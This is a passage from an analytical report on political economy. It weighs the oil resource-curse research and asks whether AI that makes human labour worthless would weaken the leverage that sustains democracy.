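In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross drew on studies of single countries to explain how this money might keep a government undemocratic. It lets the government keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to ask for a say in government spending. They also have less tax to withhold. Suppose a government spends 1,000 a year and raises 900 of it from taxes on wages. If half its workers go on strike for the year, it loses 450. If 900 comes from oil and 100 from taxes on wages, the same strike costs it 50.

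The government can also buy support with jobs, subsidies and contracts, and it can keep businesses and associations so dependent on its money that none is independent enough to challenge it. Ross calls all this the rentier effect. Oil money also pays for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

The last channel, which Ross calls the modernisation effect, works through society rather than the state. A country can grow rich on oil without moving many people into factories and offices, where workers elsewhere gained skills and learned to organise. This channel is closest to the conditional claim because it depends on an economy that makes little use of most people's work.

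The historical evidence on whether taxation leads to demands for representation is mixed. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers had to answer to the merchants until oil made the merchants' money unnecessary. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money from Jordanians working abroad declined. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not asked for parliaments.

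### Comparing countries with and without oil

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He converted Polity democracy scores to a scale from 0 to 10 and compared them with fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a percentage of national income. The model allowed for income, the country's previous score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Where fuel exports were higher by 14 percentage points of national income (one standard deviation), the score was about half a point lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, it was 1.5 points lower.

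Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross points out that farming employs more people for each dollar of exports and brings the state less money. Either difference could explain the result, so this is only weak evidence that a need for workers protects democracy.

Oil also did less harm to democracy in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of twenty million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its income per person had been $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if that income had been $8,000.

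The tests of how oil harms democracy were less successful. If oil does so by keeping taxes low, allowing for taxes should shrink its estimated effect. The effect shrank by 17 per cent. Allowing for government spending on goods and services shrank it by 7 per cent, and allowing for military spending by 6 per cent. Countries with a larger share of their workers in industry were more democratic, but Ross found only weak evidence that oil had kept people out of industry. Most of oil's effect therefore remained unexplained, and the explanation based on people's work had some of the weakest support.

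Ross reports a more serious difficulty in a footnote. Oil no longer had a statistically clear effect when he used country fixed effects, as Samuels and Thomson did for tractors. The countries of the Arabian Peninsula, for example, have a great deal of oil and very low democracy scores, but they might have had low scores without the oil. Adding a variable that marked those seven countries cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent.

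### Following countries over time

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection central to their 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They collected data going back to 1800 and asked whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed this pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income rose and fell together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no resource curse when they used statistical models with country fixed effects.

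Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the long period had hidden a recent change. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the rent from poorer countries' oil. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the state's share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, that protection should have begun at about that time.

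The table gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

| Oil and gas produced per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| More than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| More than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later period's yearly rates, a dictatorship without much oil would have had about a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic over the 22 years, compared with 29 per cent for one with more than $100 of oil per person and 15 per cent for one with more than $500. Oil-rich dictatorships missed most of a wave of democratisation that reached other countries, but oil did not make them less democratic than they had been.

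This explains how Haber and Menaldo could look at the same countries and see no resource curse. If democracy scores rise by 10 points in the oil states and by 30 everywhere else, anyone who follows only the oil states will see an improvement. Late in their article, Haber and Menaldo did make one comparison with neighbouring countries that had no oil. Andersen and Ross repeated it with the data split at 1980 and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy after that date in all four versions, although one of the estimates was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

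Their reply is persuasive about the timing, but the effect in their full models is modest. With the dividing line at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. With the line at 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. They estimate that oil accounts for about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984. They also say they cannot prove that the nationalisations were responsible. Oil prices jumped in the same decade, and anything else that kept the Middle East out of the later wave of democratisation would produce a similar pattern. The models allow for how democratic each region was, which makes the second explanation less likely.

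Later research has not ended the dispute. Ross (2015) reviewed the literature and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, thought researchers were perhaps further from agreement than a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, found no consensus that a general resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that a lot of oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

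Most of the countries that Haber and Menaldo studied never stopped producing oil, so it is useful to look also at countries where production has declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows countries past their production peak and finds that their governments became more democratic as production fell. This is hard to explain if oil states are undemocratic only because of their culture or history.

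### Coal miners and oil pipelines

The historian Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009) offers an explanation based more on workers than on taxes. As Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017) summarises his argument, coal needed miners to dig it, railwaymen to carry it and stokers to shovel it into furnaces, and any of these groups could stop the supply. Miners also worked underground, far from their managers, where they could plan a strike unobserved.

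Mitchell argues that workers before coal wanted a better life just as much, but lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen to those demands" (reprinted in *Democracy and fossil fuels*). Coal gave workers one, because every factory, office and home that ran on steam or electricity depended on the same few mines and railway lines.

Pressure or pumps bring oil out of the ground, and pipelines and tankers carry it. Far fewer people handle it, and a tanker can change course if one port is on strike. *Five theses on sabotage in the shadow of fossil capital*, which builds on Mitchell, adds that companies designed this system to be hard to interrupt.

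But a small workforce can have great leverage if the state depends on the revenue it produces. In the earlier example, the 900 that used to come from millions of wage earners now depends on a few thousand people in the oilfields. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, cut the country's exports to very little and helped bring down the Shah within months, though the revolution did not make Iran a democracy. In Venezuela, oil workers and managers went on strike in December 2002 to force President Hugo Chávez from office, but he dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in power.

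Mitchell's account also does not easily explain the history of some countries that burned coal. The Soviet Union depended on miners and railwaymen for decades without becoming democratic, while western Europe switched much of its energy supply from coal to imported oil after the Second World War and stayed democratic. By then, European workers had the vote, and most of them still had jobs in which they could strike. Ross's figures cannot separate the effects of oil and coal, because his measure of oil exports includes coal.

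### Citizens with benefits and workers without rights

The rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closest to supporting people without needing their work. Citizens pay little or no income tax, the state provides schools and hospitals, and in Kuwait and Qatar most employed citizens work for the government. Few of these governments would lose much revenue if their citizens stopped working.

Yet these economies depend heavily on labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the building, cleaning, driving and nursing. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on one employer. Some governments have loosened the rules, but migrants still cannot vote and can rarely become citizens, and an employer can usually replace a low-paid worker with another from South Asia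 or Africa. In this report's terms, most of them supply abundant labour, and their bargaining power is weak partly because of the law. The Gulf monarchies are therefore poor evidence about an economy without workers. They do show that a state can rely on one group for work, look after a different group, and give neither control of the government.

Some oil states provide their citizens with benefits such as hospitals, although a ruler who does not need people's work has no obvious reason to pay for them. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths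 fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion in the south. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that rulers who face a lasting threat of revolt pay people rather than give them the vote. It also means that people whose work is not needed can still receive substantial benefits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this when it states that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

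Kuwait gave its citizens some political power as well as payments. From 1963 it had an elected parliament that questioned ministers and blocked laws, although voters paid no income tax. Evidently people want a say in how a government spends oil money even when none of it came from their wages. But emirs closed the parliament in 1976 and 1986, and in 2024 the emir suspended it again for up to four years. Kuwaitis had little power to stop these closures because they had little to withhold that the government needed.

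### Did earlier democracy save Norway?

Norway is the standard counterexample. According to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, about 30 per cent of its state revenue comes from oil, and it has put the proceeds into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, explains that when the country found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an attentive press.

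Broader evidence supports the idea that timing matters. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* summarises research on 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak. Andersen and Ross note that other studies have found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies.

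Guyana already held competitive elections when it began producing oil in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not transformed its politics as the resource curse theory predicts. They see serious threats to its democracy, but trace them to ethnic divisions, winner-take-all elections and politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules. However, Guyana has had oil income for only a few years, so it is a weak test of the theory.

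Venezuela is the main warning that an oil state can lose its democracy even after decades of elections. It held competitive elections for forty years after 1958 while oil dominated its exports, so oil did not prevent democracy from starting or from lasting a long time. Its democracy then broke down under Chávez and his successor.

The good record of oil-rich democracies is the most encouraging evidence from oil states for the conditional claim, because that claim is about people who already have the vote. But Norway's government has always needed its people's work. If oil provides 30 per cent of state revenue, much of the other 70 per cent comes from taxes on what Norwegians earn and spend, and most adults have jobs. Britain and the United States, which Ross also lists among the democracies that oil did not visibly harm, depend on oil even less. No democracy has yet lived mainly on a resource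 while most of its citizens had no work that anyone needed. Norway's democracy may have lasted because of its institutions, or because its workers kept enough leverage to protect those institutions.

### Is AI the new oil?

Drago and Laine think that AI able to replace workers would be more like oil than like the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who live off it would not need ordinary people for revenue. A government would then have no financial reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and they would treat a shift towards the revenue mix of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a sign that the resource curse is taking hold. But Norway is a democracy, so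 the source of revenue alone cannot be a reliable warning.

The Congo is a misleading example of what can go wrong, though Drago and Laine use it, as does Woodhouse. The $24 trillion that Drago and Laine mention is the value of minerals still in the ground, which fund nothing until someone mines them. The country has also suffered long wars. And foreign mining companies want Congolese labour because it is cheap, as Woodhouse acknowledges. The country's people are poor and easy to replace, but their work is still needed.

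The comparison with oil is stronger on taxation, but it depends on who receives the money. Andersen and Ross found no resource curse in the decades when foreign companies kept most of the oil rent. AI profits also go to companies first, so by this reasoning the rentier effect would begin only when governments came to depend on taxes from those companies. Until then, the danger would come from the companies' wealth and influence, and studies of oil states offer little evidence about that.

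Many governments might struggle to collect such taxes. An oil well cannot move, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that the most profitable part of AI is intellectual property, which a multinational can book in whichever country it likes. In the paper's simulation, a tax on robots misses these profits, while a levy on digital services raises revenue equal to 3.7 per cent of national output. A country that uses foreign AI and cannot tax it would be more like an oil importer than an oil state, except that its people would also have lost their wages.

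The modernisation effect does not carry over easily either. It concerns countries that grow rich without moving many people into industrial and service jobs, and rich democracies made that move long ago. AI might take those jobs away, but a country that loses them already has educated voters, unions and rival parties, so it might not behave like one that never had many such jobs.

Drago and Laine argue that AI could be worse than oil in other respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries that need skilled people, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Oil states also need human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines replaced them too, rulers might lose the fear of revolt that led Oman to build hospitals. Drago and Laine therefore expect dictatorships with such AI to neglect their people, and think democracy is probably necessary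 to avoid this.

A milder version of the problem could arise while people still had well-paid work. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in twelve industrialised countries, because automation would increase output enough to outweigh workers' smaller share of it. But they warn of something like a resource curse if workers own little of the capital. Those workers would still be in a much better position than the citizens of a rentier state, because the government could tax their wages and they could withhold their work.

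According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. He argues that a government with its own oil income has less need to tax the rich, who therefore have less to fear from poor voters. This would not apply to AI if the rich owned it, because voters without wages could then be supported only by taxing the owners' machines. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite has most to gain from ending democracy in that situation.

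## If AI did all the work, would the historical argument apply?

Farm machines and oil each removed only part of people's leverage. AI might remove most of it at once, but only if it made human work nearly worthless. Economists disagree about whether it would.

### When wages would collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break every job into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do them all. Until then, automation lowers wages by crowding people into the tasks that machines cannot yet do, while investment in more machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. In simulations where workers initially receive 66 per cent of income, wages keep rising if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do every task within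 twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh show that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo, whose model caps wages without driving them to zero, suggests that much of today's work might survive because future growth does not depend on it and companies may never bother to automate it (Fortune, 2026).

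Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a preference for human contact will save many jobs. He notes that many people already find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist. In January 2026 he thought that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs, but that it could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The labour share of income had already been falling for other reasons, though it is still far from zero. In the United States it fell from about 64 per cent in the post-war decades to 58 per cent, according to Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*.

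### The case that democracy would fail

In *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), the political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk apply Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. In that theory, an elite tolerates democracy when it would lose less to voters than it would by repressing them. Automation could change both losses. A large, poor majority would vote for more redistribution, and machines could replace the police and soldiers whose loyalty rulers have always had to secure. Disorder would also do the rich less harm. Today they need managers, secretaries and janitors to come to work, but a general strike would barely disturb the owner of an automated company. Drutman and Mounk add that the rich in North America and Western Europe became firm supporters of democracy only after the Second World War, when inequality was unusually low and a large middle class did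 not ask for much redistribution.

On this view, the last two centuries were an exception between two kinds of economy that suit democracy badly. Landlords lived off cheap labour before industrialisation, and owners would live off machines after automation. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so dictatorship would be a return to normal. That long record is weak evidence by itself, because mass literacy is about as recent and nobody expects it to disappear for that reason.

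Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, and that its "implicit social contract" may break down once they lose that leverage. Amodei adds that AI could create personal fortunes of several trillion dollars. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, had wealth worth about 2 per cent of the country's yearly output. A similar share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei advises billionaires to support a well-designed tax, because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But this warning has force only while ordinary people still have some power. Billionaires could ignore them once they had lost their leverage, so the advice applies only to the years before full automation.

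Elections could also lose their force without anyone abolishing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which officials hand work to AI because it is cheaper and because rival states are doing the same, and politicians rely on it to draft and interpret laws. Citizens still vote, but neither they nor their representatives understand the government's decisions well enough to change them. If the government supports everyone with money from AI, it gains leverage over them, because it can stop paying. Redistribution could therefore end poverty and still leave people politically weaker.

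*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who lose power gradually still have some at every stage, and they could use it to slow automation or change who benefits from it.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) stresses that rich and poor have always depended on each other. Feudal lords specialised in fighting and could not have grown their own food or managed their estates alone, but a family with capable robots could do both without other people's help. In Carvalho's example, a family stops making cars for sale and uses its factory to make robots, which do the housework and grow food on the family's land. The family sells nothing and employs nobody, so it pays no sales, payroll or corporate tax.

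Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but disastrous outcome. A government could respond by taxing the land and the factory themselves, since governments taxed property long before they taxed wages. The example therefore shows a weakness in today's taxes more than a limit on taxation. It is harder to know whether a government could make such a family pay.

Competition between countries might also stop favouring democracy. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research suggesting that democracies spread partly because they outperformed dictatorships. One study found that countries' income per person rose by about 20 per cent after they became democratic. Democracies have also won most of their wars, and they handled information better than the Soviet Union, whose central planners could not keep track of a whole economy. If AI did the inventing, fighting and planning, dictatorships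 could have the same advantages. However, studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and democracies may win wars because they choose carefully which ones to start.

The record of rich democracies is encouraging. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. Half were in countries below $2,500. One possible reason is that a dollar matters less to people who are already rich, so they resist taxes less fiercely. Fast growth could strengthen this effect. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grows by 18 per cent a year after full automation. After ten years, an owner whose income grew at that rate could give up 80 per cent of it and still be as well off as at the start.

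Boix acknowledges that high incomes may have protected democracy only because they came with greater equality, which AI could reverse. Research that von Knebel cites found that economic development makes countries less likely to start sliding towards dictatorship, but does not help stop a slide already under way.

### Which sources of power would be left

The table takes the links between labour and democracy one at a time and assumes that human work has become worthless.

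| Mechanism | What it did in the past | If labour were worthless | For democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Workers could stop production | Vanishes | Worse |
| Revolt | The poor could threaten to seize property | Weakens if machines replace police and soldiers | Worse |
| Soldiers | Rulers needed people willing to fight | Vanishes if machines do the fighting | Worse |
| Taxes | Rulers bargained with people who could withhold revenue | Vanishes for wage earners, strengthens for owners of AI | Worse |
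| Exit | Workers could leave for better terms elsewhere | Weakens for workers | Worse |
| Skilled workforce | Employers gained from public schools | Vanishes | Worse |
| Fear of redistribution | Elites resisted a wide franchise | Strengthens | Worse |
| Need to coerce workers | Elites resisted a wide franchise to keep labour cheap | Vanishes | Better |

Strikes, wage taxes and employers' need for skills all depend on the value of work, so they would disappear together. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 per cent in Britain. A British government would have to replace that money just as far more people needed support. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal with AI companies, which would gain influence over what the state pays for.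 A government in this position would have to consult a handful of companies, as kings once had to consult the merchants whose money they needed.

Support for schools could weaken well before machines can do every job. As *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, families and employers have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to master it soon. Boix adds that AI companies with few employees may oppose spending on education they don't need, while voters with no prospect of a good job may prefer cash. Less education could also harm democracy because educated people have been good at organising against dictators.

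Revolt is different, because people can riot whether or not anyone wants their work. England's Swing rioters influenced an election even though machines were already replacing them. The power of revolt depends on whether a government can keep order without human help. In the past, soldiers and police could refuse to fire on a crowd, but Amodei worries that a few people might one day command an automated force without anyone else's cooperation. A country might automate its offices and factories and still rely on human soldiers. Its citizens would then keep some protection, but that protection would depend on the goodwill of the army, and armies have ended democracies as well as defended them.

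Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt did much to bring about democracy. If so, losing that fear would be less serious. One piece of evidence is that countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is a poor test, because a crowd without guns can still threaten an elite by burning barns or blocking streets. It also has little bearing on the countries where researchers have measured unrest directly.

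The loss of soldiers' leverage would be a smaller change from the present. Rich countries gave up mass armies decades ago and kept the vote. The loss would matter more this time because voters would also lose their power as workers and taxpayers.

Being able to leave gave workers power because other places wanted them. Colonial Pennsylvania welcomed people who had lost the vote in Virginia, and Chicago's factories hired people whom Mississippi's planters no longer needed. A state that supported its citizens from the output of machines would have a reason to turn newcomers away, since each would need a share of the money and add almost nothing to it. People might then be free to leave but find that no other country would admit them.

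Boix and von Knebel disagree about whether capital would still be able to move. Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile, since digital know-how is useful anywhere, and therefore expects the owners of wealth to fear voters less. Von Knebel sees a danger that AI will resemble oil, which is tied to one place and easy for a government to tax or seize. The owners' fear of voters may depend on whether most of the profit comes from software, which can cross a border in seconds, or from data centres and their power supplies, which cannot. If it comes from software, the rich would have less reason to overthrow democracy, but voters would also be able to raise less money from them.

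On balance, the rich would probably fear redistribution more. In the earlier model, a fall in the labour share from 50 to 5 per cent raised what the rich lose under democracy from 38 to 89 per cent of their income. Voters might also demand more redistribution if nobody could plausibly describe a fortune as the reward for hard work.

### Why slavery is a poor guide

Only the last row of the table favours democracy, and because of it, most of the analogy with slavery no longer holds. Slave owners and labour-dependent landlords opposed extending the vote partly because they profited from controlling workers. An owner could not profit from controlling someone whose job a machine does for almost nothing, as in the earlier example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory leads to the same conclusion. If the work is worth 1 and the state pays every citizen 20, an employer would have to spend more on threats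 than the work would bring in.

Work that customers want a human being to do would still be valuable, but if millions of unemployed people applied for a few thousand such jobs, employers could find willing workers at low pay. Employers would then have little reason to own workers, as Domar argued about crowded countries.

The record of slave societies gives no reason to expect people to be enslaved once machines can do everything, but it suggests that an outnumbered elite may still oppose democracy. Jamaica's planters and the white settlers of southern Africa wanted cheap labour, but they also expected to lose any fair election. Automation would remove the first motive but not the second. In Mississippi, the closest case to this, many planters still feared Black voters after machines had replaced Black field workers.

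Being needed also gave people without rights some protection. A lord who let his serfs starve would have lost his harvest, and an owner whose slave died lost money. Lords and slave owners therefore had a selfish reason to keep people alive, though serfdom and slavery were still inhumane. Carvalho argues that an elite served by robots would have no material interest in the health or welfare of everyone else, and that feudalism might look humane by comparison.

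Carvalho suggests a different precedent, the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. In one respect this fits worthless labour much better than slavery does, because settlers in Canada, Australia and much of the United States mainly wanted indigenous people's land and had less use for their work. The settlers built lasting democracies among themselves and kept many indigenous people out of them. Until 1960, for example, most people with legal Indian status in Canada could vote in federal elections only if they gave up that status. But these were conquered peoples whom the settlers regarded as outsiders, and they had never had the vote in the settlers' states. Citizens of an existing democracy would start from a much stronger position.

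The argument about leverage applies to full automation better than the one about slavery, because it depends only on whether someone needed the workers, not on whether they were slaves, tenants or factory hands. Full automation would weaken or remove most of the ways ordinary people put pressure on rulers. But the argument cannot establish that democracy would then fail. Planters in Louisiana took the vote from workers they needed, and India held elections before it had many industrial workers, so leverage was not sufficient for democracy, nor always necessary. The pessimists also extrapolate from cases in which people lost one kind of leverage to a future in which they lose nearly every kind.

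### If some people were still needed

Wages could collapse long before machines could do every task. Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with machines that can do about 61 per cent of tasks. The table uses their equations and starting figures to show what would happen if AI learned more tasks before companies could build any more machines.

| | Start | Later | Wages at their floor |
|---|---|---|---|
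| Tasks that machines can do | 61% | 70% | 82% |
| Total output (start = 100) | 100 | 119 | 131 |
| Wage (start = 100) | 100 | 83 | 36 |
| Labour share | 66% | 46% | 18% |

Once machines can do more than 82 per cent of tasks, the remaining tasks no longer keep everyone busy, so some people have to compete with machines and the wage falls to what a machine earns. Labour would be abundant, as on the crowded estate, but people would still be needed for the remaining tasks, because in this model nothing gets made unless every task is done. No single worker could bargain for much, but a union of all of them could stop production by going on strike. They would lose that power only when machines could do the last of the tasks.

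*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a related result by assuming that machines never learn some essential physical task. The labour share then settles at the weight of physical work in production, however cheap computing becomes. If that weight is 0.3, workers keep receiving 30 per cent of national income. In Restrepo's own version, machines do all the essential work, and people keep only jobs that growth does not require. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth decoupled from human labour. Such a country could have full employment and hardly any leverage, so the number of people with jobs would be a poor measure of their political power.

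It is unclear how long physical work would remain beyond AI's abilities. Amodei points out that machines already do much of the physical work in factories, and he expects powerful AI to speed up the design of robots and then to control them. Physical jobs might therefore protect people only for a while.

Who keeps the remaining jobs may matter as much as how many there are. In 2021 Boix thought the most likely outcome was "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. Korinek and Suh model a shrinking group of superstar workers who earn more and more. These workers could stop the economy, but they would have little reason to do so on behalf of everyone else. They would be rich enough to fear redistribution, and an elite could win them over with high pay, much as the rich man in the *Poor Man's Guardian* paid off the five strongest of his twenty creditors.

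If machines could not do the work of nurses, carers and electricians, the people with leverage would be numerous, closer in income to those without work, and have relatives and neighbours who lived on public money. Athens offers a loose parallel, since its fleet needed thousands of poor men rather than a few experts. Boix relied on research from 2017 that ranked jobs involving new ideas among the safest from computers. Amodei's account that AI already writes almost all the code for some of Anthropic's engineers suggests otherwise.

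Poorer democracies could lose leverage without becoming rich from AI. Many of them attract factories by offering cheap labour, but a robot costs much the same everywhere. Boix expects companies to move production back to rich countries, closer to their customers. Workers in the poorer countries would lose their jobs, and governments there would have no AI industry to tax. Incomes in those countries are also well below the level at which Boix finds that democracies have been safe.

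Even a temporary collapse in wages could leave people without political rights long after their work became valuable again. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to rise again around the ninth year, once companies have built enough machines to make human work scarce. Nine years would be enough time for an elite to change the rules on who can vote. Louisiana removed almost all its Black voters from the rolls in about three years, and it took nearly seventy years for most Black residents to regain the vote.

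Workers who expect to be replaced can use their leverage while they still have it. Dorrell describes two American strikes in which workers did this. Screenwriters stopped work for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. Dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won protection only against fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded because their employers still needed them, and both used their power to protect their own jobs. To protect the political position of people in general, workers in many industries would have to act together before most of them had felt any loss.

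## What could keep a democracy going once nobody's work is needed?

Once employers needed nobody, strikes like those of the screenwriters and dockworkers would achieve nothing, and a democracy would have to depend on other things, such as votes, laws, wealth or property. Rich countries already have all of these. But a government can repeal a law or empty a fund, whereas a strike costs an employer money even where it is illegal. So a hard test of any substitute for labour is whether it would survive a government that wanted to cancel it.

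### Voters without jobs

Most Americans have no job at any given time, as the editor John Thomason points out in an introduction to Matt Bruenig's *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026). They include children, pensioners and full-time carers. Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, argues that AI would add to this group without creating a new kind of problem. Market economies pay people for their work or their capital, and many people have little of either, so rich countries tax and pay benefits. Americans already move from a job into joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Universal benefits, higher taxes and more public ownership would help people who lose their jobs, whether to machines or to a recession, and productive machines would make the benefits easier to afford.

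Bruenig's argument is about income, but the example of pensioners suggests that something similar holds for political power. Pensioners cannot strike, and they produce little for the market. Yet in most rich democracies they vote at higher rates than young adults, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions.

However, pensioners live among people who work. Workers pay for most pensions and have reason to defend them, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Workers' leverage may also protect the elections in which pensioners vote. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, suggests another difference in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology. He says Americans accept that retired people have earned their income, but show little respect to people of working age without jobs and invest too little in children.

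These groups do not show whether votes or past work matter more, because children have neither and jobless adults, who can vote, are a small minority. In an automated economy, people without wages would be most of the electorate, which should make them much harder to ignore. But respect for past work would not last, because people born after wages collapsed would have no years of contributions to point to.

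### How safe are rich democracies?

Machines that did all the work would probably make a country very rich, and rich democracies have rarely fallen. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that wealth protects existing democracies but does little to create new ones, as Przeworski's later work also found. No democracy had ever collapsed in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices, roughly Argentina's level shortly before its 1976 coup. Thirty-two democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that line, while 39 of 69 poorer ones had fallen.

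A perfect record over 736 years does not prove that the risk is zero. If each rich democracy had a 0.4 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collapse in that time. At that rate, a democracy would have almost a one in five chance of collapsing within fifty years.

Later researchers have disputed both of Przeworski and Limongi's conclusions. Boix and Stokes challenged the finding that income does not help bring about democracy, and Boix's *Democracy, development and the international system* argues that development both creates democracies and stabilises them. *Income and democracy* (2009) raises a more serious doubt. It uses country fixed effects, the method that weakened the evidence on tractors and oil, to test whether a country becomes more democratic as it grows richer. The link between income and democracy then disappears, and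 so does the link between income and democratic survival. One explanation is that events long ago put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. If so, wealth produced by machines would not protect a democracy, although whatever had protected it before might continue to do so.

Hungary's recent history has weakened the case for a safe income level. The country was well above Przeworski and Limongi's line in the 2010s, when Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the election rules and its allies took over much of the press. By the end of the decade, V-Dem no longer classed Hungary as a democracy. It still held elections and had no coup, so a researcher who counts only the overthrow of elected governments would not record a collapse. In a rich country, an elected government that weakens democracy in this way is a more likely danger than a coup, and a record of avoiding coups is little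 guide to that danger.

### Votes, laws and the control of force

If a state keeps its power to tax, voters could use that power to share out what the machines produce. In 2023, members of an online forum debated whether voters would keep control of such a state. The debate began with a post called *The benevolence of the butcher*, after Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post describes a hypothetical world in which 10,000 people own all the machines. These owners could trade with one another and leave everyone else with nothing, so a basic income would depend on their kindness.

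A commenter replied that states can collect taxes by force and don't rely on kindness, and that in a democracy the voters formally control the state. The post had dismissed shares in AI companies as pieces of paper, but the commenter pointed out that the rich also depend on paper, since nearly all an owner has is a legal title and the expectation that the courts and police will uphold it. Legal rights can therefore last a long time even when their holders could not defend them physically.

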